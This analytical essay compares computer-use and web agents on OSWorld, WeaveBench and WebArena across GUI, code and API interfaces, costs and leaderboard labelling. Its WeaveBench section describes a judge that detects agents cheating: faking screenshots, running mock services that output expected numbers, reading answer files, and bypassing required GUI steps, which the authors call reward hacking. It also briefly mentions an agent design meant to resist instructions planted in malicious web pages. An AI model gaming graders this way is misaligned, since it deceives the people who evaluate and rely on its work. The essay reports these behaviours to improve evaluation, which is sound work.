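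Three yes-or-no columns show whether the agent received the accessibility tree, whether it could run code as a separate action ("coding action"), and whether it tried each task several times before choosing one attempt ("multi-rollout"). The table also gives the step limit, the number of runs and the date.

Some of these settings matter as much as code does. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no coding action, scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Agent S3, a framework from the company Simular, scored 62.6% using GPT-5 with one attempt per task and 69.9% with ten. The accessibility tree is now almost irrelevant among the top results. AutoGLM-OS is the only agent scoring above 35% that used it, and a later version did slightly better without it.

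OSWorld 2.0 is a more extreme case. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly equal partial scores of about 49% with 500 steps. Yutori lists GPT-5.5 at 46.7% and Opus 4.7 at 20.3% with 150 steps. In that comparison, GPT-5.5 could send several actions at once and Opus 4.7 could not, so GPT-5.5 could do more in the same number of steps.

The GUI-only group on OSWorld-Verified, "Foundation E2E GUI" (E2E stands for end to end), contains general and specialized models that had neither the accessibility tree nor coding actions. It leaves out all agentic frameworks, even those without coding actions. UiPath's Screen Agent, for example, has "No" in all three columns but appears only in the full table. The group therefore excludes both extra tools and extra scaffolding around the model, so anyone who wants to compare every agent without coding actions has to pick them out of the full table.

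According to OSWorld's documentation, testers should report whether they ran all 369 tasks or only 361, but Yutori's copy has no column for this. The effect is small but not trivial at the top of the table. An agent that passed 86.0% of 361 tasks and failed the other eight would score about 84.1% on the full set.

### The standings and what they compare

Intelligence-Indeed Agent, an agentic framework with coding actions, led in August. Claude Fable 5 came second at 86.0% without coding actions, 4.2 points (about 15 tasks) behind. Pointer Agent, a framework that used Claude Opus 4.7 and coding actions, scored 83.6%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% without coding actions. Entries with and without coding actions were thus mixed near the top. Each of these entries had only one run. Where developers repeated their runs, the standard deviation ranged from 0.2 to 2.2 points.

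Model developers reported most of the newer scores without verification. Steel.dev's *OSWorld* leaderboard (2026), a tracker updated in October, ranks Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max first at 86.1%. According to the tracker, self-reported results can differ in step limits, operating system images and tool permissions. Anthropic reported 78.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 using its own revised agent program, 6.4 points above the verified result of 72.1% for the same model. Both runs allowed 100 steps.

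The entries that scored 90.2% and 86.0% differ in model and agent program as well as in whether they could run code, so we can't tell from the gap how much running code helps. The table below, from Yutori's copy, groups verified results by model. All the runs allowed 100 steps and one attempt per task.

| Model | Without coding actions | With coding actions |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 23.0% alone, 51.0% with Jedi-7B, 56.0% with Agent S2.5 | 53.1% with GTA1, 59.9% with CoAct-1 |
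| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.1% with UiPath Screen Agent | 66.0% with Agent S3, 74.5% with HIPPO Agent, 76.3% with VLAA-GUI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% alone | 81.5% with Pointer Agent |

For o3, a better agent program added about 30 points without any coding action, while the best result with coding actions was 3.9 points above the best without them. For Opus 4.5, the results with coding actions are spread over ten points, and the lowest is slightly below the result without them. Sonnet 4.6 gained 9.4 points with Pointer Agent, but that program may also have helped in ways other than coding actions. Coding actions probably help, but we can't tell from these results by how much.

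The choice of group also affects the apparent trend. In the summer of 2025, CoAct-1 led with 60.8%, 17 points ahead of the best general model, Claude Sonnet 4, at 43.9%. A year later, the overall leader was only about four points ahead of the best model in the GUI-only group. Comparing these two gaps overstates how much clicking has caught up with code, because much of the original gap was between frameworks and single models. Agent S2.5 had already reached 56.0% without coding actions in 2025.

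The leaderboard could fix this by asking developers whose agents can run code to submit a second run with that action switched off and everything else unchanged. XLANG Lab has cut the time for a full evaluation from more than ten hours to less than one by running up to 50 virtual machines at once. A second run would take little extra time, though developers would have to pay for the model twice.

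There is also some evidence that an agent's rank on OSWorld depends on the kind of work the benchmark contains. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people set their own tasks, watched two anonymous agents attempt them, and chose the better one. CoAct-1, which mixes code with clicks, had led OSWorld-Verified but came fifth of 12 in this comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 came first. Users judged 52.0% of its attempts correct, compared with 41.8% for CoAct-1.

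Wang and colleagues found that CoAct-1 was competitive on technical work such as debugging but often chose code on general tasks where clicking would have worked better. The comparison somewhat favours GUI agents, because the researchers removed tasks that didn't suit a GUI and users watched a screen recording that showed little of the work done by code. CoAct-1 also received only 110 votes. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about assuming that an agent that leads a benchmark with the help of code will also lead on the tasks people give it.

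A separate ranking for every combination of settings would divide the entries too finely. Three approach types and three yes-or-no columns make 24 possible categories, even without step limits. Many would have one entry or none, and a developer could claim first place in a category that nobody else had entered. It seems better to have two main rankings, with and without coding actions, and to leave the other settings as columns.

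Even two rankings wouldn't end the argument about what the benchmark is for, because people will mostly quote one of them. Yutori puts the GUI-only table first on its page, but names the leader of the full table in the opening lines.

### WebArena, BrowserGym and OSWorld-MCP

WebArena gives readers less help in identifying an agent's interface. Song and colleagues' hybrid agent scored more than twice as high there as their GUI-only agent, although both used GPT-4o. A reader who saw the two scores listed without the action spaces might reasonably conclude that one model was far better than the other.

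BrowserGym, ServiceNow's open-source framework for running web agents on WebArena and other benchmarks, lets the evaluator choose the agent's action set. The set can include any combination of actions on numbered page elements, clicks at screen coordinates, navigation between pages, and switching between tabs. The evaluator can also let the agent send Python code that controls the browser. Researchers can therefore test the same model on the same tasks with different action sets. Because the description "tested on WebArena with BrowserGym" omits which actions were allowed, the paper or leaderboard should print the action set beside the score.

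*OSWorld-MCP* names the added interface in its title. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way for software to offer functions that a language model can call. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) observe that earlier evaluations mostly tested GUI skills and overlooked tool calling, so they add MCP tools to OSWorld. An agent must then decide when to call a tool and when to click.

The overall benefit of adding tools to the GUI can be small. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares results from earlier work, in which success on OSWorld-MCP rises from 40.1% with the GUI alone to 43.3% with tools as well. On MCPWorld, a similar benchmark, success is 70.7% with the GUI alone, 53.2% with the tools alone and 75.1% with both. An agent with both can choose whichever is convenient, but most of the tasks it solves don't require both.

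### WeaveBench

*WeaveBench* (June 2026) requires agents to use both routes. Li and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia and Tsinghua University accepted a task only if the agent had to combine the GUI with the command line or code, switch between them more than once, and carry information across several applications. The benchmark has 114 tasks in eight fields, including office documents, web development, server administration and 3D design.

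In one task, the agent notices a surge of failed requests on a monitoring dashboard, edits the web server's configuration file, and returns to the dashboard to check whether the change worked. In another, it plays a desktop game until it finds a bug, then fixes the source code. In the best run for each task, agents used a median of 76 tool calls and switched between the GUI and the command line 16 times.

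Li and colleagues tested agents that all had the same kinds of tools. They started with existing coding agents, which had a terminal and file tools, and added a screenshot tool and nine GUI actions such as clicking, dragging and typing. They then varied the model and the agent program separately.

With OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 35.1% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 33.3%. The best combination was Opus 4.7 with Claude Code, at 41.2%, but Opus 4.7 passed only 13.2% with Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. GPT-5.5 passed 35.1% with Codex CLI and 14.9% with Claude Code. Labeling results by interface but not by agent program would therefore leave out a difference of up to 28 points.

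Li and colleagues also ran a matched comparison in OpenClaw. Opus 4.7 passed 1.8% of the tasks with only the GUI tools, 3.5% with only the command line, and 35.1% with both. Three OpenAI models showed a similar pattern. This supports the claim that the tasks require both interfaces, but two details make the result less dramatic than it looks.

First, Li and colleagues attribute the GUI-only failures to screenshots filling the model's context (the amount of text and images it can take in) before the task ended. A program that discarded old screenshots might do better. The tasks also require both structured data and screenshots as evidence, and for 11 of the 114, this requirement is the only reason both interfaces are necessary. The comparison therefore doesn't show how often ordinary work needs both, although 91 of the tasks each trace back to a public post describing the problem.

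The judge, an agent running GPT-5.5, grades the process as well as the final state. It examines the finished files, the screenshots and the record of the tested agent's actions. It splits each required item into three to eight conditions and marks each as satisfied, partly satisfied or false, with evidence. It also gives eight ratings between 0 and 1 for things like following instructions and using tools correctly. The final score is the lower of the average rating and the correctness of the required items, so a good process can't make up for a bad result. A task passes at 0.8 or above.

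The judge also looks for nine kinds of cheating, such as drawing a fake screenshot, starting a mock service that outputs the expected numbers, or reading the answer file. If it finds one with high confidence and can quote the evidence, it gives the task a score of zero. All agents are warned about these practices beforehand. An agent that can't capture a screenshot may leave it out, but it loses the points for that item.

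A version of the judge that saw only the final deliverables passed GPT-5.5 on 53.5% of the tasks, compared with 33.3% for the version that read the action record. GPT-5.5 was judging its own work, but a co-author spot-checked the verdicts. The drop shows that the action record contains information that matters for the score. It is not evidence against using code where the task allows it, because the nine forms of cheating are mostly fabrication. Li and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks use the record to check whether the agent followed the task's policy on interfaces. They classify using the command line to bypass a required GUI step as a form of reward hacking.

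### A terminal inside the GUI

The main difficulty with ranking agents by interface is that a GUI-only agent can often open a terminal window, type a script and run it, as some did in OSWorld 2.0's official baselines. Every action the agent takes is a click or a keystroke, but the script carries out the task. A "No" in the coding action column of OSWorld-Verified means that the agent had no special action for running code, but it may still have run code this way.

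Agents also perform GUI actions through the shell. On WeaveBench, GPT-5.5 took screenshots through a shell command 2.2 times as often as it used the provided screenshot tool. It also moved the mouse, pressed keys or managed windows through shell commands 521 times. GUI actions made up 33.9% of its calls when classified by the tool called, and 62.9% when classified by what the calls did. If WeaveBench's command-line-only condition allowed such commands, it wasn't a pure test of working without the GUI either.

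| What the agent does | Label by the tool it used | Label by what it did |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks through a menu | GUI | GUI |
| Opens a terminal window and types a script that edits a file | GUI | Code |
| Runs a shell command that clicks a button | Code | GUI |
| Runs a script directly that edits a file | Code | Code |

Labelling agents by tool is easy because the evaluator decides which tools to provide, and the label fairly describes what the developer built. But it puts an agent that types scripts into a terminal in the same category as one that works entirely through menus, and supporters of a GUI requirement want to distinguish the two.

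Labelling by what the agent did needs a more detailed rule. The rule would have to define where typed text counts as code, since a browser's developer tools and the Python consoles inside some applications can do much the same work as a terminal. It would also have to specify whether an agent that makes all its changes through the GUI may run a command to read something, such as a list of files.

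A GUI-only ranking would need exceptions on OSWorld, because the terminal is one of the applications under test. Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, and Xie and colleagues note that on some tasks the agent needs the machine's password to obtain administrator rights. Removing the terminal would make some of these tasks impossible or much harder. The ranking could leave them out or allow the terminal only where the instruction asks for it, but either choice would produce a score that readers shouldn't compare with existing scores.

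Evaluators would then need a way to enforce the rule. They can easily remove the terminal program from the virtual machine, which leaves little to interpretation, but an agent may find another console. Reading the action record afterwards would catch that, but a person would have to check thousands of actions, and an automated judge will make mistakes.

It would also have to set a consequence. A benchmark that requires the GUI would mark the task as failed. If both routes are legitimate, it makes more sense to keep the pass and move the result to the hybrid ranking, because the agent did what the user asked.

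A less restrictive solution is to publish, with every score, which tools the agent had and how much it relied on code. The share of actions that run code is a poor measure of reliance, since one script can replace 80 clicks. A better measure would be the number of passed tasks in which code made the change that the grader checked. Researchers could start counting these now for OSWorld-Verified, using the action records that its maintainers already publish.

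## What API access adds on WebArena

Researchers who argue for giving web agents an API often rely on a result from Song and colleagues, who ran three agents on all 812 WebArena tasks, all using GPT-4o. The browsing agent solved 14.8% of the tasks, the API-only agent 29.2% and the hybrid agent 38.9%. Much of the hybrid's 24-point lead over the browsing agent is due to how weak that browsing agent was. In later comparisons on GitLab, the effect of API access ranges from a gain of about 30 points to a loss of 10.

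### How the three agents worked

All three agents ran in OpenHands, an open-source platform for building and testing agents. The browsing agent worked from each page's accessibility tree and had about 14 browser actions. The API-only agent used CodeAct, a design in which the model acts by writing code and reading the output. It received the task, the site's address, a username, an access token that let it use the API without logging in, and information about the site's endpoints.

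How it received that information depended on the size of the API. The map has 53 endpoints and the forum 31, so Song and colleagues put their full documentation in the prompt. GitLab has 988 and the two shopping sites share a set of 556, which is too much text to include every time. For these sites, the agent worked in two stages:

1. The prompt listed every endpoint with a short description, such as "List commits in a project".
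2. The agent chose an endpoint that looked useful and passed its name to a function called get_api_documentation, which returned the inputs, the output format and an example.

The agent then wrote its request. If the request failed or the endpoint was wrong, the agent could look up another endpoint. The prompt advised the agent to look at the API's reply before writing code to process it, and told the agent not to ask the user for clarification.

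The hybrid agent received the instructions for both routes, along with a browser already logged in and open at the task's starting page. Its prompt required it to try APIs first and browse only when no useful API was available. After using an API, it had to open a page that could confirm the result. Ending on a relevant page could also help with tasks that WebArena grades by the final URL.

The model did not always follow these instructions. One task asked for the email address of the person with the most commits to a project called "ai". The API-only agent found it with a single request to GitLab's list of contributors. The hybrid agent never tried the API and browsed through the commits until it reached the 15-step limit.

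### Where the extra successes came from

The last column below converts the percentages into numbers of tasks.

| Site | Tasks | Browsing | API-only | Hybrid | Tasks gained by hybrid over API-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 180 | 12.8% | 43.9% | 44.4% | 1 |
| Map | 109 | 20.2% | 45.4% | 45.9% | 0 |
| Shop | 187 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 25.7% | 1 |
| Shop administration | 182 | 22.0% | 20.3% | 41.2% | 38 |
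| Forum | 106 | 10.4% | 18.9% | 51.9% | 35 |
| Two sites together | 48 | 10.4% | 8.3% | 16.7% | 4 |
| All | 812 | 14.8% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 79 |

(The API-only figure for the map doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks, but 50 successes there would match the overall total.)

With an API instead of a browser, the agent solved 117 more tasks, including 56 on GitLab and 28 each on the map and the shop. A hybrid agent with both an API and a browser solved another 79, including 73 on shop administration and the forum. On GitLab, the map and the shop, the hybrid agent did almost exactly as well as the API-only agent.

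On shop administration, the browsing agent solved 40 tasks, the API-only agent 37 and the hybrid 75. This is about what we would expect if the two routes suited different tasks and the hybrid usually found the right one. Some tasks also benefited from using both routes. One was to delete all the negative reviews of a product called "Sybil running short". Song and colleagues found no endpoint for reading or deleting reviews, and the browsing agent needed too many steps to find the product and work through its reviews. The hybrid got the address of the product's page from the API, went straight there and deleted the reviews.

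The forum results are harder to explain this way. The browsing agent solved 11 forum tasks and the API-only agent solved 20, so together they solved at most 31. The hybrid agent solved 55, including at least 24 that neither of the others solved. Combining the routes within a task may account for some of these, especially as the researchers had added endpoints to the forum. But the hybrid may also have been better at browsing, since it ran in a different agent program with a longer prompt and a browser that was already logged in.

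### What the hybrid's choice of route shows

Song and colleagues also report how often the hybrid succeeded by each route. The counts below come from their appendix, where the percentages differ slightly from those in the main text. These counts add up to all 812 tasks and to the hybrid's overall score.

| Route taken | Tasks | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser and API | 650 | 268 | 41.2% |
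| API only | 64 | 25 | 39.1% |
| Browser only | 98 | 23 | 23.5% |

The agent succeeded on 23.5% of the tasks it attempted only by browsing and about 40% of those where it used the API, but this difference does not show how much the API helped, because the agent chose its own route and chose differently on different sites. Of the 98 browsing-only tasks, 72 were on the shop, where it did badly by every route (23.6% by browsing, 21.4% by API and 27.7% with both). If the agent had performed at its average for each site, it would have solved about 29% of the 98 tasks, so the mix of sites explains more than half of the gap between 23.5% and its overall 38.9%. The agent may also have browsed when it could find no good endpoint, and those tasks were probably harder.

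Some of the 650 tasks in the first row did not need both routes. The prompt included an instruction to check API results in the browser, so a task the API had already completed would usually count as using both.

*Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) cites the hybrid's 24-point lead as evidence for its thesis that direct API access, where available, is better than browser automation. But the hybrid used the browser in 748 of the 812 tasks. The API-only agent's 14.4-point lead is the relevant figure for replacing the browser with an API, and on shop administration that agent did slightly worse than the browsing agent. One reason, according to *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, is that an API usually offers a much narrower range of actions than the site's pages.

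### Steps and cost

The API did not save many steps on average, and it made each task much more expensive.

| Agent | Steps per task | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing | 8.4 | $0.1 | about $0.70 |
| API-only | 7.8 | $1.2 | about $4.10 |
| Hybrid | 8.5 | $1.4 | about $3.60 |

The last column shows the cost per task divided by the success rate. The browsing figure is rough because a reported cost of $0.1 could mean anything from 5 to 15 cents, but each browsing success cost at most about $1. Moving from the browsing agent to the hybrid added $1.30 to the cost per task, or more than $5 for each additional success.

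Most of the expense came from the documentation. The list of GitLab's 988 endpoints made the prompt very long, and the API-only agent cost $1.7 per task there, compared with $0.6 on the forum. Tasks that could be done entirely through an API took an average of 2.1 calls, and the agent spent most of its other steps reading documentation, fixing errors and checking its output. Song and colleagues think the higher success rate justifies the higher cost, and suggest that retrieving only the relevant endpoints would reduce the cost.

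### Better browsing agents of the same period

Song and colleagues compare their agents' scores with those of several others. AWM (Agent Workflow Memory), which saves reusable routines from earlier work, solved 35.5% of WebArena's tasks. SteP, whose prompts were inspired by those tasks, solved 36.5%. Both are browsing agents, and they scored more than twice as high as the browsing agent in the experiment. The hybrid agent beat AWM by 3.4 points, or about 28 tasks, and SteP by 2.4 points.

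The results by site show which of the gains depended on the API. The hybrid had improved greatly on the forum, but its 51.9% there was still below AWM's 54.7% and SteP's 57.5%. It solved 25.7% of the shop tasks, about half of SteP's 50.8%. It kept a clear lead on GitLab, with 44.4% against AWM's 35.0%, and on shop administration, with 41.2% against 29.1%. On the map it was only slightly ahead.

The comparison shows that better browsing could produce most of the same gain, but not that an API is worth only three points. AWM had a memory and SteP had prompts suited to the benchmark, while the hybrid had neither, and AWM or SteP might have improved further with an API. The matched result still holds for the agents in the experiment, but it is little evidence of what an API would add to a good browsing agent.

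### Scores with newer models

Published scores have since risen far above the hybrid's 38.9%. *Surfer 2* (2025) reports that its computer-use agent solved 69.6% of WebArena with one attempt per task, including 77% on the forum and 58% on the shopping sites. IBM's browser agent CUGA had reached 61.7%. An agent therefore no longer needs an API as a main route to do well on the benchmark, but comparing these scores with the hybrid's can't isolate what an API would add, because the models and agent programs also differ.

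The same caution applies to *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a newer benchmark with different tasks. Two coding agents, Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, share the lead at 62.3%. GenericAgent, another agent program, scores at most 30.3%, with both Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap may not come from using code instead of clicks, because the models differ as well as the programs, and a coding agent can also control a browser.

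Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a much better test in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, comparing agents on 581 tasks from a corrected edition of WebArena. They excluded tasks that use the map or span two sites, and changed the graders so that agents without a browser could pass. Two of their agents used ReAct, the usual loop in which the model chooses one action at a time. One could only browse, while the other could also call an API and received notes on how to use it.

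Unlike the first two, the third agent, Baya, writes a complete program before it sees any content from the site, then runs it. This is meant to keep the agent from following instructions in malicious text on a page, but Baya also solved the most tasks with each of the three models.

| Model | Browser only | Browser and API | Baya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 59.0% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.9% | 70.7% | 78.5% |
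| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.0% | 70.4% | 72.8% |
| Average | 55.1% | 66.7% | 77.8% |

The comparison between the two ReAct agents is the closest to the 2024 experiment. Adding the API gained 11.6 points on average, about half of what it had gained with GPT-4o. It also raised the cost per task from $0.16 to $0.34, a much smaller increase than Song and colleagues found.

The gain was again uneven across sites. Averaged over the three models, API access raised the success rate from 56% to 80% on shop administration, from 60% to 75% on GitLab, and from 58% to 63% on the shop. It made no real difference on the forum, where the rate was 43% without the API and 42% with it. The hybrid had also had an advantage on shop administration in 2024, but its large advantage on the forum that year did not recur.

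Many shop administration tasks involve collecting records from long tables. One asks for the name, email address and phone number of the customer with the most cancelled orders. The browser-only agent struggled because it had to go through many pages of orders and keep count. Both agents with API access solved the task with two endpoints and some code. An API seems most useful for this sort of work. Shop administration and GitLab are the two sites where adding an API brought a large gain in both studies and where the 2024 hybrid also clearly beat AWM.

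On the shopping site, the GUI is sometimes the shorter route. A person can repeat an old order by opening the order history and clicking "Reorder". Through the API, the agent has to look up the customer, find the order, create a cart, add the item, supply the shipping and billing details, and submit the order, with a chance of error in each request.

### How much of Baya's lead comes from the API

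Baya's 77.8% reflects more than access to an API, because Chow and colleagues built the API by hand, starting from what each site provided. Where a function existed only on the pages, such as voting on the forum, they wrote a script to operate the browser and presented the script to the agent as another API function. When the agent calls one of these functions, the site receives a series of clicks, as with web verbs.

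This probably helps explain why Baya solved between 83% and 87% of the forum tasks. But the ReAct agent with API access received the same descriptions of the functions and solved only 39% to 43%. Chow and colleagues suggest that having to choose between API calls and browser actions at every step may have hurt it. Baya also ran inside full coding agents such as Claude Code and could rewrite its program up to three times after a failure, while the ReAct agents called the models directly and had 30 steps. The gap in their results is therefore partly due to differences between the agent programs.

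How the agent used the API also mattered. In an earlier version of Baya, the model wrote a structured plan listing the calls to make, their order and how to use the results, and a fixed program carried it out. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, switching from these plans to Python raised the average success rate across the four sites from 66.9% to 82.4%. The largest gains were on the two shopping sites, where agents have to page through results, look up identifiers, and filter or rank what they find.

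Bechard and colleagues got a different result when they took away the ability to write code. They gave an agent a single tool that could send any request to a platform's API, with no terminal or files. With Sonnet 4.6, it solved 73.5% of their 729 tasks at $0.15 per task, compared with 72.7% at $0.56 for the terminal agent. Unlike the early version of Baya, this agent could read each reply before choosing its next request, and most of its tasks needed only a few calls. So an agent can do well with an API without writing programs if it can adjust as it goes and the task is short. Programs should matter more for tasks with many records, where Bechard and colleagues expect their single tool to do worse.

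### Why the results on GitLab disagree

GitLab is the best site for comparing the studies because all three used GitLab tasks from WebArena. It also had the largest gain from replacing the browser with an API in 2024. The table is sorted by browser-only score.

| Study | Model | Browser only | API without a browser | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | GPT-4o | 12.8% | 43.9% | 44.4% |
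| Bechard and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B | 35.6% | 52.1% | not tested |
| Chow and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 45.5% | not tested | 75.3% |
| Bechard and colleagues | Qwen 3.6 27B | 59.6% | 61.7% | not tested |
| Chow and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.9% | not tested | 77.3% |
| Chow and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.5% | not tested | 72.1% |
| Bechard and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 81.4% | 71.3% | not tested |
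| Bechard and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.9% | 80.2% | 80.3% |
| Bechard and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.9% | 76.5% | 77.7% |
| Bechard and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.6% | 79.8% | not tested |

(Baya is left out because its API includes browser scripts.)

The API usually helped weak browsing agents a great deal, but strong ones did as well or better without it. This is partly because a low score leaves more room for improvement. However, apart from GPT-4o and the two small open models, Gemma and Qwen, every agent with an API scored between 71% and 81%, while the browser-only agents ranged from 45% to 85%. Most of the disagreement about how much an API adds therefore comes from differences in browsing performance.

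Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the clearest example because two of the studies tested it. It scored about 77% in both when it had access to both routes, but with only a browser it scored 64.9% in one and 82.9% in the other. API access therefore seems to raise the score by 12 points in the first study and lower it by five in the second. The studies used different selections of tasks, different wording and different graders, so the scores are not strictly comparable. But these differences are unlikely to explain an 18-point gap in browser-only scores when the scores with both routes were nearly the same, so the browsing agents themselves probably differed a good deal. The stronger one could also run JavaScript on the page.

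Bechard and colleagues estimate a standard error of about three points for GitLab scores near 80%, so the difference between the two routes with Opus 4.6 could easily be chance. The ten-point difference with GPT-5.4 is less likely to be. When they combined the results of all four leading models and sorted the tasks by type, browsing was significantly better in two categories, including social actions such as following a user or starring a project. These actions take one click on the page, but an agent using the API has to look up an identifier first.

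The other category was reading and listing information, where browsing succeeded 74.9% of the time and the terminal 67.6%. The difference came from questions such as who had made the most commits, or how many a user had made on a given day. GitLab displays these totals on its pages, so the browsing agent could read them, while the terminal agent had to work them out from the project's history. Browsing agents thus did better at counting commits, the task that had best shown the advantage of an API two years earlier, in 2024.

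Costs have moved in the opposite direction. With Sonnet 4.6, the browsing agent cost $0.88 per GitLab task and the terminal agent $0.28. The browsing agent had to process long accessibility trees and screenshots, while the terminal agent received no documentation and relied on the model's existing knowledge of GitLab's API. Giving the terminal agent documentation raised its cost to $0.48 without clearly improving its success rate. A strong model using a well-known API may therefore not need the documentation that accounted for most of the cost in the 2024 experiment.

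Agents with access to both routes have not reliably combined the strengths of each. On Bechard and colleagues' 330 ServiceNow tasks, the terminal agent with Sonnet 4.6 solved 55 that the browsing agent failed, and the browsing agent solved 51 that the terminal agent failed. An agent that always picked the right route would have solved 89.1%. The hybrid agent solved 72.1%, slightly less than either agent alone, because it used the browser for 82% of its actions even though its prompt recommended the terminal for working with data. With Opus 4.6, the hybrid solved 83.0%, more than either agent alone. Choosing the route is evidently a separate skill, and GPT-4o's failure to use the contributors endpoint was an early example of an agent choosing badly.

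### Shopping through four interfaces

Agents have also been compared on tasks outside WebArena. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, built four simulated online shops and gave agents 91 tasks, such as finding the cheapest offer for a product or completing a purchase. They tested four ways of using the shops:

- **HTML:** the agent browses the shops' ordinary pages.
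- **RAG (retrieval-augmented generation):** the agent searches a collection of pages gathered from all four shops in advance, and uses separate functions to buy things.
- **MCP:** each shop offers its own API functions through the Model Context Protocol.
- **NLWeb:** each shop answers questions in ordinary language and returns results in a standard format.

The main measure is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of returned products that are correct with the share of correct products that the agent found. These are the averages over four models:

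| Interface | F1 | Tasks fully completed | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 0.67 | 57% | $0.52 | 291 s |
| RAG | 0.77 | 68% | $0.10 | 50 s |
| MCP | 0.75 | 62% | $0.27 | 62 s |
| NLWeb | 0.76 | 64% | $0.10 | 53 s |

Browsing was much slower and more expensive, and somewhat less accurate. However, the difference in accuracy isn't due only to the interface, because the browsing agent had to use the shops' own free-text search, while the other three had a search engine that matched products by meaning. A shop could use the same search engine for the search box on its pages, and the browsing agent would then probably have found more of the right products.

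The advantage also depended on the task. For clearly specified products, F1 was 0.77 with HTML and at least 0.90 with the other interfaces. For vague requests, such as a compact keyboard for remote work, F1 was 0.63 with HTML, 0.61 with RAG and 0.59 with MCP. GPT-5 fully completed 60% of the vague searches and 75% of the searches for the cheapest product by browsing, compared with 47% and 69% through MCP.

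On purchase tasks, which depend less on search quality, agents averaged an F1 of 0.92 with MCP and 0.77 with HTML. Agents could also complete purchases through the ordinary pages, and GPT-4.1 earned the only perfect score that way. But GPT-5, which did very well with MCP, scored only 0.64 by browsing. Steiner and colleagues found that results varied less from model to model with MCP.

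## How much of OSWorld can be done without the GUI

A desktop agent can often avoid the GUI even when a program has no published API. Spreadsheets and most programs' settings are stored in files, which a script can edit directly. A high OSWorld score is weaker evidence of GUI skill the more of its tasks can be done this way.

Epoch AI read the OSWorld tasks and judged that about 45% need little or no GUI work. WeaveBench (Li et al.) reports a higher share, with a command-line agent that couldn't see the screen passing 79.1% of the tasks.

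### Reading the tasks

Epoch AI's review covers 361 tasks. One of its two authors inspected every task and judged whether an agent could do it with only a terminal, or could avoid much of the clicking by using a terminal and Python scripts. The other author gave a second opinion on a random sample, and the published percentages reflect how often the two agreed. The percentages are therefore informed judgments about what agents could do rather than counts from actual runs.

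About 15% of the tasks, or roughly 54, need only a terminal. In some, the user explicitly asks for it. For example, LibreOffice Writer has frozen, and the user wants the agent to force-quit it from the command line without restarting the computer or losing other work. Other tasks can be done either way. An agent can install a VS Code extension from a file by clicking through the editor's menus or by typing one command.

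In a further 30% of tasks (about 108), the agent is meant to use the GUI, but commands and scripts can replace much of it. Spreadsheets are the clearest case, because Python packages can edit them directly. One task asks the agent to fill every blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. The agent can identify the right spreadsheet by looking at the one open on the screen, then run a short script that goes down each column and fills the gaps. Epoch AI points out that a person would not work this way, though the grader accepts it.

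Tasks in this second group may still need some GUI work, so the 45% is the share of tasks in which the GUI matters little. The reviewers thought an agent could finish only 15% of the tasks entirely without the GUI.

The reviewers also found models using scripts when they had no tool for running code. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4 had to collect contact details from documents into an Excel table, it installed openpyxl and pandas, two Python packages for working with spreadsheets and other tables. Epoch AI saw this in some runs but did not count how many.

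### Running an agent that can't see the screen

Li and colleagues tested this by running GPT-5.5, at its medium thinking setting, on OSWorld with two sets of tools. The command-line agent ran in OpenClaw and acted only through the shell and code. It received no screenshots and controlled the browser through an automation interface, which lets a program load pages and read or change their contents. The vision agent saw screenshots and used the mouse and keyboard. Both agents had the same tasks, instruction wording, virtual machine and grader, and their prompts differed only in how they described the tools.

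The command-line agent passed 79.1% of the tasks in an average of 14.3 turns, where a turn is one exchange with the model. The vision agent passed 77.3% in an average of 29.0 turns.

| Application | Command line | Vision | Difference (points) | Turns, command line | Turns, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIMP (images) | 57.7% | 42.3% | +15.4 | 17.9 | 24.7 |
| VS Code (code editor) | 82.6% | 72.7% | +9.9 | 7.0 | 13.8 |
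| LibreOffice Impress (slides) | 89.4% | 82.6% | +6.8 | 12.1 | 27.7 |
| VLC (media player) | 76.5% | 70.6% | +5.9 | 12.0 | 13.3 |
| Chrome (browser) | 72.5% | 70.2% | +2.3 | 24.2 | 28.2 |
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 91.5% | 89.4% | +2.1 | 9.8 | 30.3 |
| Operating system | 70.8% | 69.6% | +1.3 | 6.6 | 10.6 |
| Several applications | 79.2% | 83.7% | −4.5 | 16.4 | 42.3 |
| Thunderbird (email) | 73.3% | 78.6% | −5.2 | 19.7 | 27.9 |
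| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 78.3% | 87.0% | −8.7 | 11.3 | 27.6 |
| All | 79.1% | 77.3% | +1.8 | 14.3 | 29.0 |

The command line's largest advantage was, surprisingly, in GIMP, an image editor. Many image edits are simple operations on pixels. For example, one GIMP task, which Epoch AI quotes as typical in length, is to fill the background layer with green and leave the other layer unchanged. A script can do this without displaying the image. Both agents still did worse in GIMP than anywhere else.

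The vision agent did better in Writer, in Thunderbird and on tasks that involve several applications. It passed more of the multi-application tasks but took more turns on them (42.3 against 16.4).

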